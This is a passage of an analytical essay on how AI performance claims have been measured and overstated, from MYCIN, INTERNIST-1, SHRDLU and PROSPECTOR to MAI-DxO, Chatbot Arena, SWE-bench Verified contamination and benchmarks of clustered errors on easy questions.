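Letsinger found that two evaluators judging the same prescription for the same patient agreed on whether it was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. The evaluators approved the prescription in 428 of their 800 judgments, or 53.5 per cent, and two people approving at random at that rate would agree about half the time. In 53 of the 100 combinations of prescriber and patient, fewer than six of the eight evaluators gave the same verdict.

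He looked for an explanation that would make the disagreement less damaging. Neither a few odd patients or prescribers nor a difference between lenient and strict evaluators accounted for it, and there were only faint signs of rival schools of thought. In 15 instances an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to his own choice, and in 22 an evaluator rated identical treatments differently. These inconsistencies make up 4.6 per cent of the ratings, too few to explain much of the disagreement. Some may have arisen because evaluators reacted to the doses, although the researchers had asked them to judge only the choice of drugs.

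This disagreement partly vindicates MYCIN. If experts agree so little, a score of 65 per cent may be close to what a good specialist would get, and the team's original target of 90 per cent was probably unrealistic. But disagreement also pulls everyone's score towards the middle. If evaluators approved prescriptions by tossing a coin, a brilliant specialist and a poor one would both score about 40 out of 80. MYCIN therefore scored close to the faculty partly because the evaluators disagreed.

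Letsinger's most awkward result came from scoring the evaluators as prescribers. When an evaluator's own choice matched one of the ten prescriptions, as 71 of the 80 choices did, Letsinger scored it using the other evaluators' ratings. The evaluators averaged 69.9 per cent, and half of them scored higher than every original prescriber, including MYCIN.

The comparison was not quite fair because the evaluators could look at the ten prescriptions before settling on their own, and the list may have reminded them of a disease or a drug. MYCIN and the Stanford physicians had no such help. Still, the result is consistent with leading meningitis specialists being better than both MYCIN and the Stanford faculty. The 1979 article did not include the reanalysis, so its readers could not have taken this result into account.

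### How the results changed in retelling

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979) itself already overstated the results. Yu and colleagues write that MYCIN received a higher rating than any of the nine human prescribers, citing both total approvals and the majority count, but MYCIN tied with the county hospital on the majority count. They also write that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability", which ten cases could not do, although the next sentence calls for further studies in a clinical setting. The abstract states that the system "never failed to cover a treatable pathogen" but omits that the same was true of three of the five faculty members and the county hospital.

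The second study produced two headline figures. The abstract of its published report gives 90.9 per cent approval by the standards of the Stanford experts, whereas the team later wrote of about 75 per cent overall. The figures may both be correct, since half the evaluators came from elsewhere. But someone who quotes only the higher one reports how well MYCIN satisfied specialists at the institution that built it, which is the regional bias critics had raised after the first study.

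One error favoured the human experts over the program. *The Problem of Evaluation* puts the Stanford faculty's best ratings in the meningitis study at 70 to 80 per cent, higher than any faculty score in the published table. The same chapter concludes that MYCIN's 75 per cent was better than Stanford faculty could generally achieve under the same criteria. But MYCIN's score came from blood infection cases and evaluators who knew they were grading a computer, while the faculty's came from meningitis cases and a blinded panel.

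Buchanan, a co-author of the meningitis study, later described its result without the numbers. In a paper on expert systems for NASA's space station, he wrote that MYCIN's conclusions "were demonstrated to be equal in quality" to those of Stanford's infectious-disease specialists. He had just described the program's job as diagnosing the cause of an infection and recommending treatment, but the study had graded only the choice of drugs, for one disease, in ten patients. It had found a small lead with a wide margin of error, which does not demonstrate equality. A NASA engineer reading Buchanan's sentence would have had no reason to suspect this, and would not have learned that hospitals never put MYCIN into routine use.

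### INTERNIST-1 and a stronger human baseline

INTERNIST-1, the Pittsburgh program that covered all of internal medicine, got a less favourable result. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested it on 19 Massachusetts General Hospital cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. In this long-running series, an invited physician, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The program could not read the articles, so someone had to translate each one into findings its knowledge base recognised.

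Pathologists had confirmed 43 diagnoses in the 19 patients. INTERNIST-1 found 25 of them (58 per cent), the hospital's own clinicians found 28 (65 per cent) and the discussants found 35 (81 per cent). The three-diagnosis gap between the program and the clinicians is too small to rank them with confidence, but the discussants were well ahead of both.

Miller, Pople and Myers judged INTERNIST-1's performance similar to that of the hospital's clinicians but inferior to that of the discussants, and considered it not reliable enough for clinical use. A promoter could have left out the comparison with the discussants and written that the program performed about as well as physicians at a famous teaching hospital. That would have been true but misleading about how much room for improvement remained.

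### Microsoft's test on the same series of cases

More than forty years later, Microsoft researchers converted 304 cases from the same series, published between 2017 and 2025, into a benchmark called SDBench (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). They also introduced MAI-DxO, a program that directs a language model to act as a panel of five physicians. One physician keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two keep costs down and check the panel's work. The final version appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

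Earlier tests usually gave a model the whole case at once. In SDBench, a physician or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask questions, order tests and decide when to stop. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. If the physician or program orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A third model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

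The researchers checked both the gatekeeper and the judge. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five. They thought the judge had been too strict on four of those.

For the human baseline in the 2025 version, the researchers recruited 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used a text chat with the same gatekeeper and attempted cases from the 56 most recent in the set. They averaged 19.9 per cent, and the best reached 41 per cent. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, reached 85.5 per cent across all 304 cases in its most accurate configuration. Extra tests did not fully explain its accuracy, since a cheaper configuration scored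 79.9 per cent at an estimated $2,396 per case, less than the physicians' $2,963. Much of the ability came from o3 itself, which scored 78.6 per cent with only a short prompt, though at $7,850 per case.

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the researchers feared that they would find the published answers. The Stanford physicians in the MYCIN study, by contrast, could look up anything. The physicians in the newer study also had to complete as many cases as possible, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

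The 2026 version partly addressed this problem. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22 per cent without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83 per cent. References raised the physicians' score by more than half but left it 47 percentage points below MAI-DxO's. Chance in the selection of cases cannot explain a gap that large, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for a score of 83 per cent on 304 cases is about 78 to 87 per cent, far narrower than MYCIN's.

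The table compares the human baselines and the preparation of the cases in the three evaluations.

| | MYCIN, meningitis study | INTERNIST-1 | MAI-DxO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10 | 19, with 43 diagnoses | 304 complex cases, plus an emergency set |
| Human baseline | Specialists, trainees and the treating hospital | The treating hospital's clinicians and expert discussants | Individual general physicians |
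| What the people could use | Any reference works, without a time limit | The patient for the clinicians, the written case for the discussants | On the complex cases, nothing in one condition and references in the other |
| Form of the case | A full written summary | Findings translated for the program | A short abstract, with further details on request |

The main remaining doubt is about who the physicians were. Park (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams, whereas Microsoft tested general physicians working alone. Nori and colleagues had raised the same issue themselves in 2025. They called it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases, and asked whether the right comparison was an individual physician or a hospital team.

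The discussants of 1982 give a rough idea of how much this could matter, since they scored 81 per cent, close to MAI-DxO's 83 per cent. The figures are not directly comparable, because the discussants read a full account of each case and Miller, Pople and Myers counted individual diagnoses, while MAI-DxO had to request information and received one mark per case. Even so, the discussants' score makes it unsafe to assume that all physicians do as badly on this series as generalists working alone. MAI-DxO might well beat a specialist team too, and a study that included one could settle this.

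Descriptions of Microsoft's results also changed as people passed them on. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described MAI-DxO's success rate as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The physicians were experienced, but the phrase omits that they were generalists working without references. In the 2026 results, the ratio falls to about 2.3 when physicians have references. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) kept close to the study with "more than twice as accurate as general physicians at solving complex medical cases". The subheading of Park's article said the tool was 3.7 times as accurate as doctors in rare diseases and emergencies. That ratio comes from the complex cases, with physicians who had no references, and the ratio on the emergency cases was 1.7.

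Those emergency cases are the more useful guide to ordinary practice. MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent on them and physicians 47 per cent, so its lead shrank from 47 points to 33 but remained large. The 2025 version had no such set, and Nori and colleagues had warned that they did not know whether the gains would carry over to everyday conditions. They also noted that none of the 304 journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that was not there. The emergency set only partly fills that gap. *SDBench* describes its cases as coming from hospital records similar to discharge summaries, and Park reports that the patients had been admitted. The set therefore leaves out people whom an emergency physician would examine, reassure and send home, who are the ones a program that overdiagnoses would harm.

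## Test cases that were chosen, tuned to or already seen

In MYCIN's last test, someone unfamiliar with its meningitis rules picked the cases, and the team left the program unchanged. Without such precautions, a good score can reflect the choice of cases more than the program's ability. In a scripted demonstration, developers prepare a program for the inputs the audience will see. A hand-picked case is one that developers show because it went well, while leaving out others. Tuning on the test means adjusting a program until it handles certain cases, then presenting those cases as proof. Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. Developers can also test a program many times, or test many versions of it, and report only the best result. In all these situations, the reported score may be accurate but still a poor guide to how the program will do on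 new cases.

### SHRDLU's dialogue

The best-known scripted demonstration in AI is older than the expert-systems boom. For his 1971 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that simulated a table of coloured blocks and a robot arm that could stack them. Users typed commands and questions in English. In a long published dialogue, SHRDLU worked out what pronouns referred to, pointed out ambiguous questions and explained its earlier actions. It could also answer whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the object supporting it.

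Students read extracts from this dialogue for decades. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that Winograd later said he had scripted it carefully and that SHRDLU never worked reliably, even in its world of blocks. In an interview quoted on Hacker News, he recalled working through the dialogue line by line. The program would probably have answered a new question if it was close in form and content to one in the script. "Pressure was for something you could demo," he said. Nobody pressed him to make SHRDLU something another person could use to move blocks around, and he never tried to.

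The dialogue was still an achievement, because a program that could handle those sentences was new. It showed that SHRDLU could answer certain difficult questions, but not what share of a stranger's questions it would answer. To estimate that share, Winograd would have had to let strangers type whatever they liked about the blocks and count the failures. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who wrote that SHRDLU's techniques did not lead to the more general language understanding researchers had hoped for.

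### PROSPECTOR's scores on its own tuning cases

The research institute SRI International did measure the performance of PROSPECTOR, its mineral-exploration program. Each of the program's models covered one class of ore deposit and turned a geologist's observations of a site into a score from −5 to 5, with higher scores for more promising sites. *Preliminary Performance Analysis of the PROSPECTOR Consultant System for Mineral Exploration* (Gaschnig, 1979) compared these scores on known deposits with the scores that the model's designer gave from the same data. Gaschnig explained that the comparison measured how well a model reflected its designer's intentions and showed which parts needed revision.

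The following year he applied the method to a model for uranium in sandstone, designed by the geologist Ruffin Rackley. The table gives the results for eight regions, as reported in *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation* (Gaschnig, 1980).

| Region | Rackley's score | PROSPECTOR's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambrosia Lake | 5.00 | 4.39 |
| Shirley Basin | 4.95 | 4.13 |
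| Gas Hills | 4.90 | 4.37 |
| Crooks Gap | 4.70 | 4.26 |
| Powder River | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Black Hills | 3.50 | 4.33 |
| Oil Mountain | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| Fox Hills | 1.50 | 2.17 |

The average difference was 0.69, or 6.9 per cent of the ten-point scale. Gaschnig also compared the 14 parts of the model in each region, 112 comparisons in all, and found an average difference of 0.70. He concluded that PROSPECTOR reached essentially the same conclusions as its designer, and for similar reasons.

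But the team had used the same eight regions as case studies to fine-tune the model, as Gaschnig says near the start of the article. The close agreement therefore shows that the tuning worked, but it is only weak evidence of how the model would perform on other regions.

Even as a measure of fit, 6.9 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. A program that ignored the geology and gave every region 4.55, the median of Rackley's scores, would have been off by 1.06 on average, and PROSPECTOR's error was about a third smaller. PROSPECTOR did separate the six promising regions from the two poor ones. Among the six, however, its scores differed by at most 0.27, while Rackley's differed by as much as 1.5. It also rated the Black Hills above Shirley Basin, although Rackley rated Shirley Basin much higher.

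Rackley's scores were also his opinions, so a model could match its designer perfectly and still be wrong about where the uranium was. Gaschnig used the scores because no objective measure of geologists' performance was available for comparison.

The US Department of Energy then chose five further regions, and several geologists independently answered the program's questions about them. For three regions, PROSPECTOR's scores were high whichever geologist answered, with a spread of at most about 1.1 points. For a fourth, Northwest Gillette, one geologist's answers produced a score of 0.10 and another's 3.64, a difference of about five times the average error on the tuning cases. Gaschnig saw this as an advantage because the program could trace the disagreement to a few questions that the geologists could then discuss. This was useful, but the pilot did not establish whether any of the scores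 were right, because Gaschnig did not compare them with uranium found in the ground.

### The deposit at Mount Tolman

PROSPECTOR's most famous result was a stronger kind of evidence, because drilling could have refuted it. "Recognition of a Hidden Mineral Deposit by an Artificial Intelligence Program" (Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart, *Science*, 1982) describes how the program used data from earlier exploration of Mount Tolman, in Washington State, to predict the location of ore containing molybdenum, a metal used to harden steel. Later drilling supported the prediction.

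Retellings made this into the discovery of a new deposit. SRI's web page, *PROSPECTOR*, credits the program with predicting "a hitherto unknown molybdenum deposit". According to a glossary entry on textbook author Alan Dix's website, also titled *PROSPECTOR*, the program was instrumental in discovering a deposit worth $100 million in 1984. Senator writes that PROSPECTOR "was used to identify deposits of valuable metals", which makes one prediction sound like regular use.

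Geologists had long known about the deposit. Western Mining History's *Mount Tolman*, which reproduces a US Geological Survey record, dates its discovery to 1912. Bear Creek Mining leased the property in 1964 and by 1976 had drilled 45,000 feet and dug a 650-foot tunnel. A larger company, AMAX, signed an agreement in 1978, drilled another 386,827 feet and dug three more tunnels. Multinational Monitor (1980) reported that AMAX was offering members of the Colville Confederated Tribes, which own the land, $6,000 a year each for the right to mine the mountain. The 1984 date cannot be right either, because the *Science* article appeared in 1982.

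At most, then, PROSPECTOR found an unknown part of a known deposit. Showing AMAX where to drill next could still have saved the company some of the more than $10 million it spent on drilling between August 1978 and December 1980. But extending a known deposit is easier than finding ore in a region where nobody has found any, because ore is much more likely to lie next to other ore.

The prediction also concerned a single site. To estimate how often PROSPECTOR was right, a mining company would have needed the results for every unexplored site where anyone had tried it, including the failures. By the late 1980s PROSPECTOR's developers had moved away from searching for hidden deposits. According to *Prospector II* (1994), the successor program helped geologists assess the mineral resources of whole regions.

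Nobody earned the glossary's $100 million from PROSPECTOR's advice, though that doesn't count against the program's geology. The Geological Survey record lists no molybdenum production at Mount Tolman, only unknown amounts of lead, copper and silver from the 1930s. In October 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *Northwest Indian tribe strikes historic deal for mining its mountain* said a mine was expected to open in the mid-1980s. AMAX ended its lease the next year, after the company and the tribes failed to agree on a starting date. In 2006, The Spokesman-Review's *Mountain of controversy* described the ore as one of the world's largest molybdenum deposits, but it was still in the ground. The tribes had by then put a moratorium on mining, and ICT, a Native American news outlet, reported on plans for a referendum about lifting it.

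### How much the best of many scores exceeds the truth

Choosing one success from many attempts can mislead even when every attempt is equally good. Suppose a company trains several variants of a model, each of which would correctly answer 70 per cent of all possible questions of some type, and tests each variant on its own random set of 500. The scores will vary around 70 per cent by chance, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points.

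On average, the highest of n such scores exceeds 70 per cent by an amount that follows from the normal distribution. For ten variants, it is 1.54 standard errors, or about 3.2 points.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1% |

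A company that tests 27 variants and publishes the best score will therefore appear, on average, about four points ahead of an equally good competitor that tests one. If the company retests the best-scoring variant on 500 new questions, the expected score falls back to 70 per cent. The lead is smaller when all variants answer the same questions, because equally good variants tend to miss the same ones and their scores differ less.

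In practice, variants are seldom equal, and part of the winner's lead may be real. Choosing the best of several versions is an ordinary part of development. But it is misleading to report the score used to pick a version as the measure of its performance without saying how many versions were compared.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In 2025 this practice became the subject of a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate ratings like chess ratings.

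Singh, Nan and colleagues examined the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using data on about two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test several unreleased variants privately and choose which scores to make public. They counted 27 private variants from Meta alone in the period before it released its Llama 4 models. They also submitted two identical copies of one model as different models, and the ratings came out 17 points apart. A 17-point lead corresponds to winning only about 52 per cent of contests, but several other models can fall within that gap on a crowded leaderboard.

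The arithmetic above gives a rough estimate of the effect of luck. If 27 equal variants each received 3,000 votes against opponents of the same strength, with no ties, each rating would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest rating would be about 13 points too high on average. An error of that size would matter between close competitors, but it could not make a mediocre model look like a leading one.

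Singh and colleagues' second concern was unequal access to data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data from the site's contests and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7 per cent. Companies can use this data to train models on the kinds of request that visitors make. In the researchers' own experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark by up to 112 per cent in relative terms. This resembles the tuning of PROSPECTOR on its eight regions, except that the developer tunes to a type of question and to the voters' tastes, without needing to see the questions used in later contests.

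LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed the findings and said that if one company chose to submit more models for testing, this did not mean the site treated others unfairly. That answers the charge of favouritism if every company knew of the option and could use it equally, but a company that makes more attempts still has a statistical advantage.

The Llama 4 release also showed that a rating can belong to a different version from the one released, which a margin of error does not account for. Meta's April 2025 announcement cited a second-place rating of 1,417 for what it called an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Meta had disclosed that the rated version was experimental, but a reader who took the rating as a claim about the downloadable model's capability was mistaken about which system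 had been rated.

### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

A language model is trained on so much text that its developers may not know whether a test question was included. In the 1980s, a knowledge engineer who wrote a rule to correct an expert system's answer on a stored case knew which case it was. Contamination is therefore harder to rule out than the tuning of an expert system, even for a developer acting in good faith.

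SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming benchmark, was especially exposed because its bug descriptions and the fixes written by human programmers had been on the internet all along. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a description of a real bug in a public software project, along with the project's code. The model must change the code so that it passes a set of automated tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software developers had screened tasks from a larger benchmark to remove unfair ones.

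In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam tested whether models remembered the benchmark's projects. They gave models a description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. Models named the right file in up to 76 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in at most 53 per cent of tasks from projects outside the benchmark. Some descriptions give clues to the location, which may explain the correct answers outside the benchmark. The higher figure on the benchmark suggests that models remembered some of its projects, although its files may also be easier to guess.

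In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, and advised other developers to stop too. It had found that every leading model it tested, including its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the description for some tasks. This is direct evidence that the models had seen those tasks, but OpenAI's examples do not show how many points this added to any model's score.

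OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its models had often failed, and judged that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. Some checks required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others tested for features it had not asked for. Such faults lower a capable model's score and so lead to underclaiming. They also increase the advantage a model gains from contamination, because a model that has memorised the original repair may reproduce the required name, while one that solves the problem afresh can match it only by chance. Once leading scores had reached about 80 per cent, a further gain could have come from better programming or better recall, and the score alone could not show which.

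### Whether the test measures what its name promises

A benchmark with secret questions and correct answers can still mislead if it measures something other than the ability in its title. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a score on fixing bugs in a dozen well-known Python projects is good evidence about such fixes but weaker evidence about "software engineering", which also includes deciding what to build.

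In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, recording how each defined its subject, chose its tasks and analysed its scores. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About half aimed to measure abstract qualities with no agreed definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. The benchmarks came from research papers, so these figures do not directly describe the smaller number of tests that companies cite in their announcements.

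Many benchmarks also took their tasks from convenient sources, such as existing examinations. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics examination that students sit without a calculator. The examiners pick numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how the model handles large or awkward ones. Such a sample can overstate a model's ability without anyone cheating, because the questions were sensibly chosen to test people, whose weaknesses are different.

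### Private test sets and new questions

Keeping test questions private stops models from learning the answers from the internet and stops developers from adjusting a model to particular questions. Questions written after a model's training ended have the same advantage while they are new. Either measure would have prevented most of the contamination in SWE-bench Verified.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't make them more representative, and it makes faulty ones harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the tasks and the checks were open to inspection. Outsiders must trust the organisers of a private test to have got the answers right. To test a company's model, the organisers usually have to send the questions to the company's computers and trust it not to keep them.

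Neither measure prevents people from selecting which results to report. A company that may submit 27 variants to a private test gets 27 chances at a lucky score, and it learns something from each score about what scores well. Mount Tolman was a new question with the same weakness. Nobody could have tuned PROSPECTOR to ore that had not yet been drilled, but the people who told the story could still choose which mountain to describe.

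## Brittleness: failure outside the domain, without warning

Even a private test with new questions usually covers only subjects that its organisers expect the system to handle, so it does not show what happens when a user asks about something else. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that expert systems were often very impressive in their own fields, but that nearly all of them lacked common sense, which made them "brittle". He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not recognise their own limits.

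Brittleness in the full sense means that a system fails on cases just outside its intended scope and gives no sign that it has left that scope. Such a system can do harm before anyone notices. A program that is only hard to extend costs its owner money, because each new use needs more rules, but the owner at least knows about the cost. Anyone who concludes from good results within a domain that a system will work reliably at the edges overlooks the risk of unnoticed failure.

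### Inaccurate, narrow or out of date

Brittleness is easy to confuse with inaccuracy, narrowness or outdated knowledge. The meningitis prescriptions that evaluators rejected were failures, or at least disagreements, inside MYCIN's domain. They count as inaccuracy, and better rules might have prevented some of them. PUFF was narrow because it dealt only with lung disorders, but narrowness does little harm if users know about it. Knowledge can also go out of date. Researchers came to understand the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so someone would have had to add them.

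### Two weeks of tetracycline

McCarthy explained MYCIN's brittleness through its ontology, the set of things about which a program can hold information. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, the drugs against them, symptoms, test results and possible sites of infection, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Although MYCIN asked many questions about the current patient, patients were technically missing too, because it never compared one patient's infection with another's.

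When a user told MYCIN that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but cholera kills through loss of fluid, and McCarthy thought the patient would most likely die long before the drug worked.

MYCIN's rules led from facts about the patient to a treatment. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of McCarthy's lecture, points out that the program made no prognosis. A physician could not ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient might go home. The specialists who supplied the rules had considered what each treatment would do, but the knowledge base contained only their conclusions. The omission did little damage in MYCIN's own domain, where the task was to choose drugs. But a cholera patient loses fluid while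 the antibiotic kills the bacteria. MYCIN could not represent that loss, so it could not detect that its advice was inadequate.

MYCIN failed more safely when a physician entered a bacterium missing from its vocabulary. It returned "unrecognized response", and the physician knew to look elsewhere. That message seems to have come from checking the typed name against a list, not from estimating which patients the rules could handle. The cholera case was more dangerous because MYCIN had a little relevant knowledge. It accepted the organism's name and could find a drug to kill it, which was enough to produce an answer.

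*What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), a file of McCarthy's working notes, records a smaller lapse from March 1983, when MYCIN accepted amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, as a possible site of infection in a male patient. A programmer would have had to read part of the program before fixing this by changing some rules and adding one, whereas a person would just need to be told that only pregnant women have amniotic fluid. McCarthy called the usual way of changing programs "education by brain surgery" in the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture.

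Such repairs pile up, as Lenat explained in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*. Suppose a rule concludes that a patient has whatever condition he reports at the first interview. Eventually a patient lies, and the rule leads to a wrong diagnosis. The maintainer adds the clause "unless this is something the patient could lie about". This clause is about how people behave, not medicine, which is one reason the rule had left it out. Lenat hoped to cure brittleness with Cyc, a project to write down half a million facts that every child knows.

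### How people found the failures

MYCIN's formal tests covered only its own domain. McCarthy, who worked at the university that had built the program, seems to have learned of its lapses by trying it and talking to people who knew it. His notes contain a guest-account login and a reminder to ask doctors who had worked with MYCIN how much its lack of common sense mattered. A hospital manager who had read only the published scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

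Informal probing can reveal a fault but can't show how common it is. McCarthy described a few failures without saying how many other odd cases MYCIN had handled sensibly, and critics can hand-pick examples as easily as promoters can. Lenat went further and said that if you asked MYCIN to help with a broken bicycle, it would tell you what kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had. His joke is weak evidence, because MYCIN asked the questions and no physician would have answered them about a bicycle.

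McCarthy wrote that MYCIN did "reasonably well without common sense", provided that the user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. A physician would presumably know that a cholera patient's diarrhoea needed treatment too. McCarthy also asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some approved, as long as someone kept its knowledge current. Others said it was not close to usable outside experiments, because it couldn't detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that part of this caution came from programmers' habit of thinking of their users as idiots.

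A questioner at the lecture argued that, for the patient's safety, at least two of the program, the physician and the patient needed common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed it too.

McCarthy's qualification is reasonable, but it changes the capability claim. He was prepared to defend MYCIN only if the physician using it could tell when to ignore its advice. Physicians with little experience of infections had the most to gain from the program but were probably the least able to recognize when to ignore it.

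### What changed with language models

Current language models are unlikely to fail because of a gap in vocabulary, as MYCIN did. They are trained on text that discusses cholera, dehydration and death together, so they have plenty of material on why an antibiotic is not enough. They are also easier to correct. McCarthy's notes describe an ideal program that could be corrected by someone who knew nothing about its inner workings. People now correct language models in plain English, although the correction may last only as long as the conversation.

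A language model's limits are harder to state than MYCIN's. A physician could have written down what MYCIN was for, but a general-purpose model has no such list, and it can fail on an easy question after answering a difficult one. Researchers call this uneven boundary the "jagged frontier".

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for failures of this kind with a Google benchmark of 544 prompts that most people should find easy. In one, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

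The researchers tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly. The stricter measure credits a model for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 per cent, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6 per cent.

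### Errors that cluster

The drop from about 97 to 86 per cent is too small to be explained by independent random errors. A family requires 16 correct answers. If each answer had a 97 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the models would get all 16 right in only about 61 per cent of families (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The reported average is about 86 per cent, so the errors must cluster in certain families.

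Both figures would fit, for example, a model that makes no mistakes in about 85 per cent of the families and gets one answer in five wrong in the rest. A single demonstration with a prompt from a bad family would miss the problem four times out of five. MYCIN's rules were deterministic, so a tester who had found the cholera failure could have repeated it at will.

The same clustering appears in *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about changes in the land visible in four decades of satellite images. Each model attempted 226 of the questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right conclusion all three times on 193 questions, once or twice on 13 and never on 20. The table compares the observed results on both benchmarks with those that independent errors would have produced.

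| Model and benchmark | Correct on a single try | Correct answers needed | Expected if errors were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five best models, Humanity's First Exam | about 97% | 16 | 61% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Humanity's First Exam | 97.8% | 16 | 70% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, EarthRecord | 88.8% | 3 | 70% | 85.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna, EarthRecord | 40.4% | 3 | 7% | 18.6% |

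A common warning about AI agents, which carry out many steps in a row, is that their errors compound. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, writes that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks for this reason. If errors are independent and each step is 97 per cent accurate, an agent will fail most tasks of 23 steps or more. If errors cluster, the average score is a poor guide, because an agent may get through far more steps when it handles that kind of step well, while one step of a kind it handles badly can spoil a short task.

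### How much the easy questions prove

Humanity's First Exam was designed to find failures. An original question qualified only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The scores therefore do not estimate how often a model fails on everyday questions, but the selection makes it harder to dismiss the failures as gaps in expert knowledge.

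The failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 per cent of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23 per cent. Prompts with images made up 58 per cent of the benchmark, which partly explains the concentration, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A company that uses a model only for text should see fewer such failures than the overall figure suggests.

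People also get some of these questions wrong. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, below the best models, even though every original question in the final set had been answered correctly by at least three of four raters. That figure is not a baseline for the stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers, and someone who counted mugs 16 times might well make a mistake once. Saying on this evidence that people are better than the best models at easy questions would understate the models' ability.

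People have already lost their lead over AI models on SimpleBench, a benchmark of more than 200 written trick questions about everyday situations. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on it. The benchmark's website used to say that people beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent, but the team has since crossed that sentence out. Anyone who cites a particular blind spot as a lasting limit of the technology may have to make the same correction.

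### The same question in other words

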